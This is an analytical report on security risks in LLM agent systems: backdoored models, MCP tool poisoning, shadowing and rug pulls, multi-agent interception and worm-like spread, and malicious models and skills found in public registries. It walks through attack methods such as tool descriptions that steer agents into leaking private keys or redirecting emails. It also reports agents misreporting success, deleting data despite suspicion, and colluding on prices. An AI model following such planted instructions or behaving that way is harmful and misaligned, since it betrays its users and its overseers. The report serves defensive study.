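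Defenders can also try to detect a backdoor when it activates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity without using the trigger or any harmful behaviour. The classifiers achieved an AUROC above 99%, so they almost always gave a triggered input a higher score than a normal one. Researchers had built the backdoor for study, and one planted by a criminal might look different inside the model.

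Companies that run agents will probably benefit most from checking what the agents do. In the *SilentCall* tests, a small classifier screened every tool call, and a language model compared the most suspicious ones with the user's request. Together they caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. All the malicious uploads used the same command, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would handle more varied attacks. A false payment would also be harder to spot than an upload, because it might differ from a real one only in the account number.

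Pallakonda and colleagues found two other methods that worked. One increases the randomness of the model's output until the hidden call appears, and anyone with the weights can try it. The other compares the weights with those of a clean model trained by the same recipe, so it suits a model-hosting site rather than an ordinary customer.

Removing backdoors has been less successful than detecting them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even when someone disturbs its internal activity, improved removal without knowing the trigger. Even so, a company that finds a backdoor in a free model would usually do better to replace it.

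### Instructions in a tool's description

Tool-description poisoning doesn't require training a model. When an agent connects to an MCP server, it receives a text description of each tool, which the user may never see in full. *MCP Security Notification*, published by the security firm Invariant Labs in April 2025, showed how an attacker could exploit these descriptions.

The firm built a tool that added two numbers and also accepted a "sidenote". The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two private files, including a key used to log in to other computers, put their contents in the sidenote, and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. The coding agent Cursor followed the instructions. It requested the user's approval before calling the tool, but its dialog box didn't show the key it was about to send.

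In tool shadowing, the description of one tool changes how the agent uses another. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description said that all emails had to go to a certain address to avoid technical problems. Cursor then sent the user's emails to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The user only had to connect the malicious server, not use the adding tool.

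Invariant Labs also described the rug pull, in which a server offers a harmless tool description, waits for the user to approve it and then changes it. The firm recommended that the client (the program that connects the agent to servers) store a fingerprint of each approved description and check that it still matches before using the tool. It also recommended that clients show users the full description and more strictly limit what can pass between servers. Ten days later it released a scanner, described in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), that looks for poisoned descriptions and rug pulls. Invariant Labs develops security tools for agents, so it had a commercial interest in the problem, but it published the text of its malicious tools for others to try.

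### How often poisoned tools work

The Cursor demonstrations give no success rate. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured success rates using 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers. They used language models to write poisoned tools for these servers, which gave them 1,348 test cases. In each test, the tested model received the poisoned tool's description, the real tools' descriptions and an ordinary request. An attack succeeded if the model used a real tool to follow the poisoned description's instructions.

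The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, with the highest rate, 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. The models refused less than 3% of the time. Attacks that changed a detail of something the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, worked 46.7% of the time. Background rules that added an unrelated action, such as reading a secret file before any file operation, worked 26.7% of the time. The accounts agent is exposed to the more successful kind of attack, because a thief needs to change only the account number in a payment the company already intends to make.

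Wang and colleagues recorded the calls that models issued, so their rates measure agent compromise. They counted an attack as a failure if the agent called the poisoned tool itself, though such a call could be just as harmful in practice. These calls accounted for nearly a fifth of failed attacks.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring system impact by running real tools and then inspecting the workspace, for example to see whether sensitive data had changed. It tested ten models on 2,000 attack instances in 12 categories, and attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average. The table gives success rates for some categories, in per cent.

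| Attack | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the tool's description | 2.6 | 66.9 | 48.9 | 20.2 |
| Tool result that pretends to come from the user | 91.8 | 46.9 | 0.3 | 45.7 |
| Tool result with a false error message | 64.9 | 65.9 | 1.3 | 39.2 |
| Tool that asks for information it doesn't need | 95.0 | 93.8 | 98.8 | 76.5 |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed the false messages in tool results, but it obeyed poisoned descriptions about half the time. A model can therefore do very well on a test of hostile documents and still be easy to attack through a hostile tool. A likely reason for the difference is that developers train models to distrust tool results, while tool descriptions appear in the system prompt beside the developer's own rules. *MCPTox* also found that when attacks written for tool results were moved into descriptions,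 they worked at most 0.1% of the time on the model tested, because they didn't say when the agent should act.

The 76.5% in the last row is less alarming than it looks because, in the benchmark's example, the tool asks for the name of the language model, which is not very sensitive. The result shows that agents fill in the information a tool requests, but an agent that reveals its model's name might still protect a bank password.

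Both benchmarks used fixed attacks on models that are now well behind the leading ones. As with AgentDojo, newer models may do much better, so these rates probably shouldn't guide a purchase in late 2026.

Filtering helped only a little when Zhang, Li and colleagues tested a classifier that looks for risky tool use. It cut the average attack success rate from 40.4% to 28.7%. On GPT-5, the rate fell by about 4 percentage points, but the share of user tasks the agent completed also fell, by 14 points.

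### Who has to fix it

A poisoned tool description reaches a company the way a malicious software package does, through a registry or an installed server. It then gives the model hidden instructions, as a hidden line in an invoice can. Invariant Labs calls the attack a form of indirect prompt injection, but compares the rug pull, in which the description changes after approval, to malicious updates on PyPI, a public index of Python packages. Willison treats these attacks as prompt injection and confused deputy problems. In Cisco's lists, the same attack could fall under misleading the model, malicious tools or, if the description changes after approval, registry rug pulls in the supply chain list.

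The choice of label matters because it determines who handles the problem. Suppose the accounts agent uses an outside currency converter, and an update changes the converter's description to require that all euro payments go through a "clearing account" that belongs to a thief.

| If the company calls it | Who acts | Usual fix | What the fix can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supply chain weakness | The registry and the team that approves software | Review the tool, lock its version and block changed descriptions | Hostile text that the reviewer took for a normal instruction |
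| A prompt injection | The model's developer and the agent's developer | Train the model to resist, and limit what the agent can do | Hidden code in the tool, which needs no instruction to the model |
| A flaw in the client or protocol | The client's maker and the maintainers of MCP | Show the full text, ask again after changes and separate the servers | A user who approves without reading |

If the company classifies the converter only as prompt injection, it may wait for a more resistant model when its software team could have quickly locked the tool's version. Treating it only as a supply chain problem may lead the company to approve the tool once and never review it again. In *MCP tool poisoning*, Beurer-Kellner (2025) avoids this choice by recommending that companies examine tool descriptions as carefully as user input and untrusted code, which seems right because a description is both.

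Responsibility for backdoors in weights is usually easier to assign. In the *SilentCall* attack, the agent read only a date and no hostile text, so a prompt injection filter would have had nothing to detect. Responsibility falls first on the model's publisher and the site that hosts it. But Hu and colleagues tested a rare-string trigger that needs both a poisoned model and a planted string, so either the model's supplier or the mailbox's owner could stop it.

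A company could give such a threat several labels in its records, as Baek and colleagues do, and name someone responsible for each label. For the currency converter, the software team would lock its version, and the agent's developers would make sure no tool's description could change where a payment goes.

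## Experiments with several interacting agents

The payment agent relies on requests from the accounts agent, and these requests can go wrong in several ways. An outsider can alter a request in transit or fake its sender. The accounts agent can use its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Hostile text can spread from agent to agent, and so can an ordinary mistake. Agents can also collude, cooperating at someone else's expense. Researchers have tested all of these, but Baek and colleagues found that most agent experiments still involve a single agent. Many of the best-known results also come from models released in 2024.

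### Agents of one company, of partners and of strangers

The risk depends partly on who runs the other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, sorts systems into three tiers by the extent to which any two interacting agents are under shared control. The examples in the last two rows of the table come from *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), a summary from Australia's National AI Centre.

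| Who runs the agents | Example | Who can fix a problem |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The accounts agent and the payment agent | The company, which can change any agent, permission or message format |
| Known partners under agreed rules | A company's agent places an order with a supplier's agent | Each partner for its own agents, and all of them together for the rules |
| Strangers | An agent looks for the best price online and meets unknown sales agents and pricing bots | The company for its own agent only; the rest depends on public standards |

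Agents inside one company share an owner, so the main risks are misunderstandings, spreading errors and misused permissions. Business partners have conflicting interests, and a supplier's agent may serve its owner better by misleading the buyer's agent. When a company's agent deals with strangers' agents, Solomon advises the company to assume the other side may attack and to limit what its own agent can access.

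A company can move to a riskier tier without deciding to. If the printing firm starts using an agent to answer questions about its invoices, the accounts agent becomes part of a system the company only partly controls.

Reid and colleagues also consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected several agents. The main exception was coding tools that create temporary worker agents. Some customer service systems had one agent pass a query to a specialist, but usually only one agent was active at a time, and it received the whole original query. Most of the experiments therefore test more complicated systems than companies currently run.

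### Altered messages and false identities

An agent-in-the-middle (AiTM) attack tampers with the messages one agent receives, leaving the agents themselves intact. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a hostile language model to intercept every message sent to a victim agent. The hostile model assessed how well its last instruction had worked, then wrote a new one to suit the victim's role. The victim passed the result to the other agents in its own words.

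The agents ran on GPT-4o and worked on science questions or programming tasks. The attacker tried to make them either refuse every request or produce a specific wrong result, such as a program with an extra function that scanned the user's folders. The attacker succeeded more than 40% of the time in every combination of task, layout and software framework. Inserting the extra function was usually easier than causing a wrong answer to a science question, probably because the program still worked as intended.

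The attack worked at least 75% of the time on MetaGPT, a ready-made software development system, whichever agent it targeted. On ChatDev, another such system, it worked 45% to 69% of the time through the agents playing the technology chief and the programmer, but never through those playing the chief executive and the product chief. ChatDev specifies the goal and output of each phase, which leaves the early agents little room to pass on anything else. A payment request with fixed fields should similarly be harder to abuse than free text, though an attacker could still put a false number in the account field.

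AiTM makes the strong assumption that the attacker can already read and rewrite an agent's incoming messages. Encryption and signatures make that difficult on a company's own network. The assumption is more plausible when agents belong to different organisations, but protocols for such agents now include some protection. One of these protocols is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. An agent publishes a card listing its abilities. Another agent sends it a task, the two can exchange messages during the work, and the first agent returns a finished result. A2A uses established web standards to authenticate the agents and sign their access tokens.

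The Agent Network Protocol gives agents decentralised identifiers and encrypts their messages end to end. Agora lets agents negotiate their own message formats through shared documents, but its design assumes that everyone cooperates. Anbiaee and colleagues identify twelve risks across these protocols and MCP. For example, MCP does not require software to check that a tool belongs to the expected provider, so an agent connected to several servers can run the wrong tool.

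As with the €8,400 invoice, attackers may not need to forge an agent's identity. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on a benchmark of 300 adversarial tasks for teams of four agents, covering six types of attack. In the attack it calls impersonation, the user's request claims to come from an administrator or another authority. This worked in 82% of tasks on average when the agents themselves chose who acted next.

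This kind of impersonation is a direct prompt injection, and it would work on a single agent too. The experiments also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each model faced only 50 tasks per attack in each arrangement, so small differences between models mean little. But the runs show that an agent can notice a danger and carry on. In one run, an agent deleted all quiz records after remarking that the request to do so might be malicious.

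### Borrowed authority

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy using a set R of permitted pairs. An agent is a confused deputy if it opens a resource for a user when (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. For example, an employee without access to pay records might get everyone's salaries through an agent that has access.

The check is harder in a chain of agents, because the last agent may not be able to identify the user. The Australian report, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), notes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. The accounts agent is in the user's position when it prompts the payment agent.

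Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed how an outsider can exploit a team of agents. A user asks the team to read a file, and the orchestrator, which assigns the work, gives the job to a file-reading agent. The file contains a false error message saying that it can only be viewed by running it as a program, followed by the attacker's code. The file-reading agent reports the error. The orchestrator treats it as a routine obstacle and tells a third agent to run the file, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

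The team tested three frameworks with four models from OpenAI and Google, running each variant ten times. When the attack started from a malicious web page, average success rates ranged from 45% to 64%, while three older injection templates almost never worked. The rate depended heavily on the model. On MetaGPT, it was 90% with GPT-4o and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Some of the averages look too low. For the three arrangements in the AutoGen framework, the paper reports 58% to 64%, but simple means of its per-model figures range from 67% to 77%.

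Refusals by individual agents didn't always help. In one run, a coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and another agent ran it. In other runs, the coding agent recognised the danger but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

Triedman and colleagues argue that this is a new kind of attack, not prompt injection, because it targets the coordination between agents, but that seems doubtful. The attack is still text in a document that gets a model to do what an attacker wants, and it disguises the hostile step as part of the job, as the best injections against single agents do. The poor results of the three older templates show only that those templates were weak. Having several agents does matter in one respect, because by the time the instruction reaches the agent that runs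 code, it comes from the orchestrator and no longer looks like outside text.

Delegation can also expose data without any attack. *EAIR* (2026) describes a test in which an employee's assistant can search only a public directory, while a specialist agent can read complete staff records. The employee makes an ordinary planning request without asking for private data, and the assistant has to consult the specialist. Unique marker strings in four fields of each record show whether private details come back with the answer.

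The test varies five things:

- whether the employee's identity and permissions travel with the request
- whether the specialist regards the assistant as a trusted colleague
- whether the database tool hides restricted fields
- whether the specialist's goal is a complete answer or only what the requester needs
- whether the private details seem relevant to the request

Hiding the fields is probably the most dependable of these protections, because a model can't repeat what it never receives. Access controls aren't always enough, since an agent with legitimate access can pass on what it reads. *DelegateGuard* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, OMNI-LEAK, in which private data leaked despite access controls. *DelegateGuard* proposes a program outside the model that checks every upload, email, memory entry and new delegate before it goes ahead. The paper also recommends measuring what the model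 proposes separately from what the program allows, which is close to the distinction between agent compromise and system impact.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that every agent's authority be cryptographically traceable to a person who granted it. Such tracing would block a stranger's agent that claimed to act for the finance director. It wouldn't stop the false invoice, because the manager had ordered the accounts agent to pay the invoices due that week.

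Tests of current models have begun to appear. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) describes a failure that occurs only in systems with several agents, and its tests include Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, also from 2026, built its hierarchy of agents on an older model, a small Llama 3, and ran five trials, too few to conclude much about a company's system today.

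### How far hostile text can spread

A prompt injection becomes a worm if the agents it compromises pass it on. Suppose each compromised agent sends messages to four others. If 40% of those messages succeed, each agent compromises 1.6 others on average, which gives about 10 newly compromised agents in the fifth generation and 110 in the tenth. If only 20% succeed, the average is 0.8, and the outbreak dies out after reaching about five agents, including the first. The outbreak can keep growing only if more than 25% of messages succeed, because each agent then compromises more than one other on average.

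So a company can stop a worm without blocking every hostile message. Even at 40%, about 23% of outbreaks would die out by chance because the first few agents infected no others. The calculation assumes that every contact is new and independent, but in a small group of agents the contacts soon overlap, which slows the spread.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the best-known simulation of such an outbreak, involved up to a million agents running LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that can read images. In every round the agents formed random pairs, and one agent in each pair showed the other an image from its album and asked a question about it. The attacker put one altered image into one agent's album. The image was designed so that the agent would choose it whatever it planned to talk about, and so that both agents would then produce harmful text. The second agent saved the image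 and could show it to others. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents were infected.

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation from the study of epidemics. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier who asks a question infects its partner, and γ the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. Then

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The division by two reflects that only half the agents ask questions in any round. If β is no more than 2γ, the infection dies out. Otherwise the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, so with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, three quarters of the agents would end up carrying the image. An agent recovers when newer pictures push the hostile one out of its album, so a shorter memory protects it. Having more agents gives little protection, since if every exposure infects and no agent recovers, the infection needs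 only about 14 more rounds to spread through a billion agents than through a million.

The simulation favored the attacker because every agent used the same model, so an image tuned to one worked on all. Images altered this way usually fail on unrelated models. Company agents also don't talk at random with a million others.

Newer work suggests that spread between agents can be much harder. *Mind Viruses* (2026) tested ideas that agents might pass on in text, including through posts on an imitation social network. Infecting an agent through a post was extremely difficult, because other posts distracted the agents and retrieved posts made them more sceptical. The agents also often altered the idea, and the altered versions were very likely to fail.

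*AgentWorm* (2026) used a set-up closer to real personal assistants. Several OpenClaw agents had separate files and settings and could reach one another only through messages. The researchers planted the first infection in one agent's instruction file themselves, so the experiment measured how a worm spreads but not how hard it is to start one.

Checks between agents can make attacks much less likely to succeed. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 attack routes on a six-agent system, and four defenses together cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. These aren't exactly rates of transmission between agents, but if they were, a compromised agent with four contacts would compromise an average of 1.25 other agents without the defenses and 0.17 with them. An adaptive attacker might succeed more than 4.2% of the time, as adaptive attackers did better against many single-agent defenses.

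### Mistakes that travel

An error can follow the same path as an attack. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. The chatbot sends the booking agent an accurate summary that omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with required fields would have prevented this, because the booking agent would have noticed the missing details and asked for them.

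Such failures seem to be common. Reid and colleagues cite one study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. In another study, which used a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how much damage one faulty agent can do. Without telling the other agents, they either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors or directly changed part of its messages, by default a fifth of the lines. Performance fell by 22.6% on programming, where one wrong line can break a program, and by 9.9% on mathematics. It fell by only about 5% on translation, where a slightly worse result may still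 be acceptable, and on judging texts.

The team then let agents challenge one another's work and added an inspector to review their messages. Together, these changes recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems. That result is encouraging for an agent that handles accounts, because payments resemble programming more than translation in that a single wrong digit sends the money to the wrong place.

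Adding reviewers works best when they make different mistakes. Suppose five agents check each invoice, the majority decides, and each agent errs 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least three of the five are wrong in about 0.9% of cases:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If all five agents fail on the same invoices, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent. Even if only half of each agent's errors come from a cause that affects all five, the majority is wrong about 5% of the time.

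Real models share many errors. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Wrong votes therefore often go to the same answer. Five copies of one model would probably agree on wrong answers even more often, and an invoice that fools one copy may well fool the others.

Discussion can add to the problem, because models tend to move towards the majority view even when it is wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest using different models and adding an agent whose job is to disagree. A company could also collect each agent's answer before showing it the others'.

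### Collusion

TAMAS tested collusion set up by an attacker, who secretly instructed some of the agents to work together towards a harmful goal while the rest behaved normally. Kavathekar and colleagues report that this succeeded in only 2% to 16% of tasks, though individual results in their data run from 0% to 34%. The rate is low partly because an attack scored lower if one colluding agent did its harmful part and the other failed, even though that could still harm a company.

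Agents may also collude without being told or designed to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes research on agents that set prices for competing sellers. These agents could learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Older pricing algorithms could learn this too, but often needed long training first.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that collusion between AI agents depends heavily on the circumstances. Identical agents that valued future profits raised prices 57% above the baseline with a recent closed model and 22% above it with DeepSeek-R1. When the agents cared only about immediate profits, prices with the closed model fell 29% below the baseline. Pairing a large model with a smaller one could strengthen collusion, because the large one anchored the high price and the smaller one followed. A plain instruction to avoid collusion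 also affected the agents' behaviour.

Price collusion does not fit easily into a security framework. The company that runs the agent may profit at its customers' expense, so an ordinary check for stolen money or data would not detect it. It is mostly a problem in the second and third Australian tiers, where agents act for owners with different interests.

### Why no layout is safest

Several of these experiments compared layouts, meaning which agents can talk to which. Their results seem to conflict on chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next. Chains did badly under AiTM but well in MAMA, an experiment on leaks of private information.

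*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes MAMA, an experiment in which one agent was given a document containing invented personal details. A hostile agent tried to obtain them over ten rounds of conversation by presenting its questions as necessary for the shared task. The other agents cooperated. The score was the share of details that the hostile agent recovered.

| Experiment | What the figure measures | Chain | All agents connected | Tree or hierarchy |
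|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (AiTM), biology questions, AutoGen | Attacks that produced the chosen wrong answer | 93.1% | 43.9% | 40.7% |
| Liu and colleagues (MAMA), Llama 3.1 70B, six agents | Private details recovered | 13.0% | 25.3% | 15.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, average over tasks | Performance lost to one faulty agent | 23.7% | 10.5% | 5.5% |

The results are compatible because some experiments measure how errors spread and others measure how secrets leak. In a chain, an attacker who corrupts one agent's input affects every agent after it, and no other agent is there to correct the error. But a secret has to pass through every agent between its holder and the attacker, and any of them may leave it out. With Llama 3.1 in a chain of six, an attacker at the opposite end from the secret recovered 1.3% of the details, while one next to it recovered 21.8%. When all the agents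 are connected, more of them can catch an error, but a secret also has more routes to the attacker.

The intercepted agent's position can matter more than the group's layout. When He and colleagues intercepted the third speaker's messages rather than the second's in a fully connected group, the attack's success rate rose from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly above the rate for the chain. Chains were the layout most vulnerable to AiTM in 12 of 16 comparisons.

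The MAMA ranking also depends on the model. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini leaked only about 1% to 8% of the details, and the differences between layouts were small and inconsistent. With four agents on GPT-4o-mini, for example, a tree leaked slightly more than a fully connected group. Most of what leaked was fairly harmless, such as dates and places, and the agents almost never leaked social security or credit card numbers.

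The advantage that Huang and colleagues found for hierarchies may be partly due to their choice of systems. They compared six existing systems, two for each structure (linear, flat and hierarchical), which also differed in their prompts and number of agents. One linear system and one flat system handled only programming, the task that errors harmed most, while both hierarchical systems handled all four tasks.

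Putting one agent, the orchestrator, in charge helps against some attacks but not others. In TAMAS, attacks hidden in tool results succeeded 27.4% of the time on average with an orchestrator, compared with 56.4% when the agents took turns in a fixed order. But attacks typed into the user's request succeeded just over 80% of the time with the orchestrator, more often than in the other two AutoGen arrangements. An orchestrator is also a single point of failure, since an attacker who misleads it can direct all the other agents.

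A company with many agents can connect them differently for different tasks. It could let several agents compare their conclusions before a payment, and keep personal records with one agent that few others can query.

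## Supply-chain compromises found outside the laboratory

Companies get many of an agent's components from public registries, where almost anyone can publish a model, tool or skill. In 2025 and 2026, researchers scanned hundreds of thousands of these components. Most of those who ran the suspicious ones or read them by hand confirmed malware in less than 0.2% of the components they had scanned. However, one marketplace's own scanners had flagged 46.8% of its skills.

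Part of the gap comes from counting flawed servers together with malicious ones. A server that lets anyone on the internet call its tools has a flaw that an attacker could exploit, while a server built to send copies of the user's email to a stranger is malicious.

### Models that run code when they load

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle over six weeks in spring 2026. Their tool loads each model, runs it on invented input and records the model's requests to the operating system. It reports a model as malicious only if it observes harmful behaviour, such as reading private keys or starting a command shell. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about 1 in 2,600 of the models scanned there. By 19 August, Ali and Case had scanned another 224,164 Hugging Face models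 and found 105 more malicious ones, a similar rate.

They describe only two of the 41, and two of the 105, as real-world malware. Many of the others may be demonstrations by security researchers. Another team's test collection of 84 supposedly malicious models included 20 that only printed text or wrote a file, such as YOUAREHACKED.txt, to a harmless location.

Static scanners, which look for suspicious code without running it, raise far more alarms. On a subset of 10,000 models, they flagged 565 between them. Ali and Case checked these by hand and found that only 8 were malicious. Their own tool caught 5 of the 8, so the count of 41 is probably too low. The tool can also miss a payload that is written for Windows or that waits for a particular date or input.

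### MCP servers with open doors

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353 of them for text patterns that suggest eight kinds of weakness. The scanner reported a serious weakness in 11.1% of servers. Kraishan then checked 294 of the reports by hand and lowered his estimate to about 7.6%. Only 7 of the 42 command injection reports he checked were correct.

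Most of the serious weaknesses were servers that accepted network connections without proper authentication, often because of careless default settings. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports much the same from tests of live servers. Of 414 servers audited in July 2026, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way to control access, and the audit found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Neither scan shows that anyone exploited these flaws.

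Kraishan found no poisoned tool descriptions. If his scanner could detect every one, the true rate would very likely be below 1 in 3,700. But the scanner looks for obvious wording, and his hand-checked sample contained no poisoned descriptions, so he couldn't measure how many the scanner would miss.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises a 2025 study that reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. At that rate, Kraishan would have found almost 800 cases. The two studies probably counted different things. Many legitimate tool descriptions contain firm instructions about when the model should use the tool, and a detector can easily misclassify these descriptions as poisoned.

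The census also found that servers often change after people install them. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool descriptions, so it would show no trace of a server that changed them after approval (a rug pull).

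### Skills that scanners cannot agree on

Skills are harder to judge, because a skill is mostly written instructions and many legitimate skills tell an agent to run commands or use passwords. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 skills and compared the marketplaces' own verdicts. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, had flagged 46.8% of its skills, Skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%.

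The team then checked whether the code and documentation in each skill's source GitHub project explained what the skill did. Of 2,887 flagged skills, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is a sensible way to remove false alarms, but it treats established projects more leniently, and an attacker can take one over. The team found seven abandoned repositories that an outsider could have claimed, with 121 skills that marketplaces still listed.

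Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most careful count of malicious skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two registries and found suspicious patterns in 4,287. They ran these in isolated containers baited with fake passwords and keys, and 762 behaved in ways that needed closer review. Two researchers reviewed each of the 762 and counted a skill as malicious only if both agreed. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the 98,380 collected, and the registries removed all 157.

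The true number of malicious skills was probably higher than the number confirmed. When the team rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold, which suggests nearly 80 more among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't fired within the 60-second test. One attacker, who imitated well-known brands, published 54.1% of the confirmed skills, so the rate of malicious skills could change a lot if that attacker became more or less active.

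Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, report a much higher figure. They scanned 6,309 listings in July and August 2026, and a language model judged 5.4% of them malicious or suspicious. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat offered hacking tools, which may be openly labelled as such. The team read 140 of the listings judged harmless and found no missed threats, but did not report how many of the flagged listings were actually malicious. The difference between 0.16% and 5.4% is not evidence of a rise over six months, because the 0.16% counts behaviour that people confirmed and the 5.4% counts a model's verdicts.

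Pandey and colleagues also measured the harm a skill could do if it went wrong, and found that 49% of the listings carried some risk, for example because they could access private data and send it out. Four in five of the listings with the highest exposure had no threat verdict. This exposure may matter more to a company than the malware rate, because an attacker who injects a prompt could use a non-malicious skill that has access to the supplier database and the internet.

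*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) separates hidden malware from tools openly meant for hacking. It covers a scan of 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and reports that 82 of them, about 0.06%, hid a harmful payload behind a useful function. People reviewed only a sample of the flagged skills, so there may have been more.

Marketplaces can't rely on scanners to identify the skills that need attention. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days, and that 77.86% of its skills had no stars and no comments. Its three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Xiong and Zhang also had two experienced reviewers label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Each scanner had caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed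 attention.

Some of this disagreement is natural because ClawHub's scanners inspect different things, as *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) explains. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) compared the specific problems that scanners reported in marketplace skills and found that 79.9% of them were each reported by only one scanner.

Scanners that catch more malware also tend to flag more harmless skills. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), OSS-Detect-Backdoor caught only 26 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 17 of 60 harmless ones, while Cisco's scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills and flagged 33 of the harmless ones. At the same rates, Cisco's scanner would catch about 143 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills in the collection that Liu and colleagues scanned, but it would also flag some 54,000 others. A reviewer would have to read almost 380 flagged skills for each malicious one. Sixty harmless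 skills are too few to measure the false alarm rate precisely, but even a rate of 5% would mean more than 30 false alarms for every malicious skill caught.

### What happened in the confirmed cases

In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported the first known malicious MCP server, a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. A developer had copied the open-source server of Postmark, an email delivery service, and published it under the same name. Postmark says it had never published its server on npm. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email sent through the server to the developer's address.

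The developer uploaded the package on 15 September and the malicious version on 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team. Koi and Postmark both describe him as building up trust over 15 honest versions, but those versions spanned only two days. A public warning, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the developer had deleted the package, but this didn't remove the copies people had already installed.

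Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Paubox, which sells secure email, reports 1,643 downloads in total. The code would certainly have copied emails wherever someone used it, but none of these accounts includes a named victim or evidence of what the developer did with the messages.

LiteLLM is a model gateway, a Python package that lets a program use models from many providers, and many agent frameworks depend on it. The attack on it began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran whenever it built a new release. According to the security company Akamai, a group called TeamPCP had stolen an access token from the Trivy project. On 19 March 2026, the group used the token to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's build tool to malicious code. That code could steal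 passwords and keys from any project that ran the tool.

LiteLLM was one of them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the exposed token led to malicious releases of LiteLLM and of telnyx, a telephone package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attacker bypassed the company's normal release process and uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 straight to PyPI on 24 March. Both versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets from each computer they ran on and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

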